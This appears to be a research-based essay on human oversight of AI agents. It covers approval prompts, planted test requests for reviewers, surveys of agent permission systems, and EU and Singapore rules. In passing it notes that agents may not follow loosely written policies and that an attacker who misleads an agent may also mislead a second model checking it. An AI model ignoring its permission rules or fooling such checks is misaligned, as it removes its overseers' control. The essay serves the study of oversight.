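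In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the fullest version of the prompt took about 17 seconds longer than the ordinary one and reduced approvals of unsafe requests by 31 percentage points. If one request in 200 were unsafe, people would have to review about 650 requests with the fullest version to stop one more unsafe request than with the ordinary one. They would spend about three extra hours reading and refuse about 38 more harmless requests. That is reasonable for bank transfers but far too much for calendar entries. It could also be an underestimate, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people may read less carefully when nearly all are harmless.

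Less intrusive warnings demand less of users but may have little effect. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that places a small flag, which users can ignore, under a chatbot's answer when it detects a problem such as flattery or overconfidence. Over two weeks, nearly all of the 45 participants reported greater awareness of possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in their behavior. The flags concerned a chatbot's answers rather than an agent's actions, so this is only indirect evidence about approval prompts. Still, it is a reason not to judge a warning by whether people say it made them more careful.

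Organisations can also change the conditions in which people review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI so that reviewers keep the skills they need to spot mistakes. They also recommend separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval. A bank can do this by having one employee check another's transactions. It is much harder for someone working alone with an agent, because the only person available to check the job also wants it finished.

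### Planted tests

An organisation can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting requests that they should refuse. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Anthropic's tester study did the same with an agent, safely, by changing only the text of a prompt.

A handful of planted requests can reveal severe inattention. Suppose a careful reviewer refuses 76% of them, as people did with Hossain and colleagues' best prompt, and a careless one refuses 14%, as Anthropic's testers did. If an employer plants five requests and acts when a reviewer misses three or more, it will identify 98% of careless reviewers and wrongly single out 9% of careful ones. Smaller declines take many more planted requests to detect. Measuring one person's refusal rate to within ten percentage points could take nearly 100.

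Planted requests may also improve attention, since they make bad requests less rare. If one prompt in 200 is harmful, a reviewer who considers wrongly approving and wrongly refusing equally bad should refuse only when the evidence favours harm by 199 to 1. If planted requests raise the share that deserve refusal to one in 20, 19 to 1 is enough. Planted requests help only if approving one matters to the reviewer. Anthropic's testers had nothing to lose, and reviewers who assume that every suspicious prompt is a test may feel the same. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest responding to missed tests with a break, a change of task or retraining, so that a miss has a consequence that isn't purely a punishment.

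The tests have to resemble real mistakes. If every planted request is a command to erase a whole disk, reviewers may learn to look for that and still miss a confidential file going to the wrong client. The tests also use up part of the alert budget. If an office worker can read ten prompts a day, one daily test uses a tenth of that capacity.

Employers could use signals that are easier to collect, such as whether people spend less time on each prompt while approving just as many. But time can mislead. In Yan's experiment, the people who approved the most overreach had not rushed, and reviewers who know that their employer tracks reading time can wait before clicking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

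### Burden and control in agents' permission systems

Two reviews from 2026 compared how agents obtain permission, and both found that systems tend to demand a lot of users or give them little say. Wang and colleagues examined 21 deployed systems and 59 academic papers, as of April. They sorted the methods into five groups and judged how much effort each requires.

| Method | Deployed systems using it | Effort for the user | Main weakness |
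|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on folders, networks and tools | 16 of 21 | Moderate | Permissions widen and rarely shrink |
| Approval of individual actions | 15 of 21 | High | People stop reading |
| Written policies | 14 of 21 | High | Precise rules are hard to write, and agents may not follow loose ones |
| Labels showing which data to trust | 0 of 21 | High | Few people think about data in this way |
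| Automatic comparison with the user's request | 0 of 21 | None | Users cannot see or correct the check |

Wang and colleagues conclude that human participation is indispensable, partly because companies had independently chosen methods that involve people and none had adopted the automatic comparison. This part of their argument is now weaker, because Claude Code's auto mode makes this kind of comparison and is the default for many users. Popularity is also weak evidence that a method works. Wang and colleagues rate approval of individual actions as a strong safeguard because nothing sensitive happens without consent, but most of Anthropic's testers consented to a dangerous command.

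Their other arguments are stronger. A user's request often leaves out facts that decide whether an action is acceptable, and no model can recover information it never received. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead a second model that checks it. These are good reasons to leave some questions to people, though they do not show that people will answer well.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that allow a different policy for each user. It identified three aims: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. No proposal fully achieved all three. Twelve tried to reduce the user's effort, usually by accepting rules in everyday language or predicting what the user would want. Of those 12, five also had enforcement that gave the same answer every time and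 two had precisely defined rules, but none had both.

Instructions that are easy for a user to write can be hard to turn into rules a machine can apply. To enforce "Don't share anything private with suppliers", something has to decide what counts as private and who counts as a supplier. If a language model decides, its answer may change from one day to the next. If the user has to define every term, they take back most of the work the instruction was meant to save. Automatic translation into precise rules is still unreliable. Wang and colleagues cite one system that generated only 71% of the rules it needed, leaving the other restrictions missing without the user knowing.

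Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that its permission settings covered, and they found no way to approve any in advance. They could not set any browser permissions in its agent mode, which controls a web browser. Claude and Codex asked users by default but also appeared to use automatic reviewers, which gave users little information about how they reached decisions. Unlike most of the academic proposals, the commercial agents let users change their permissions later.

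However, an agent that asks about everything gives its user complete control without necessarily protecting them, because the user may approve everything. In Yan's experiment, people's sense of control did not indicate how well they were protected. A comparison of permission systems should therefore include planted harmful requests as well as a list of users' choices.

### What regulators ask of human oversight

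According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's summary, the European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse what it does. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi object that such governance rules set out what overseers should be able to do but include little about whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

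The duty does not necessarily require a person to approve every action. Someone who sees a hundred prompts an hour can refuse any of them but is poorly placed to notice an anomaly. Reviewing ten well-chosen cases, with the power to stop the system at any time, may come closer to what the law is meant to achieve.

Singapore has addressed agents more directly, though so far without binding rules. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a proposed framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Fintech News Singapore, it covers agents that act on their own, for example by making payments or approving credit. It sets out how a financial institution can authorise an agent's actions, trigger human review and record decisions before the agent acts. Baker McKenzie stresses in *Singapore MAS publishes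 agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

MAS's broader guidelines on AI risk, issued on 7 October 2026, do state supervisory expectations, and they apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that institutions should meet the first group of expectations from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* places human control of AI systems in the second group. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for AI agents.

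Under the guidelines, controls should be proportionate to risk. The Straits Times reports that basic policies are enough for uses where poor performance is unlikely to do serious harm, such as drafting emails or summarising internal notes, while decisions about credit or insurance need stricter controls. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*, a commentary that predates the final text, says that human oversight should also take account of automation bias and decision fatigue. If so, a bank could not meet the expectation just by showing that an employee had clicked "approve".

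Banks also have a financial reason to examine their checkpoints. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that human oversight accounted for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Halving that oversight would cut those costs by more than a third, so a bank will be tempted to do it whether or not the reviews are useful.

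Pan proposes keeping a record of where human review catches serious problems, changes what the agent does, or only adds delay. He accepts that accountability may still require a checkpoint where people rarely intervene. But a record of interventions has the same weakness as an approval rate, so the bank would also need planted requests or random audits of the approvals.
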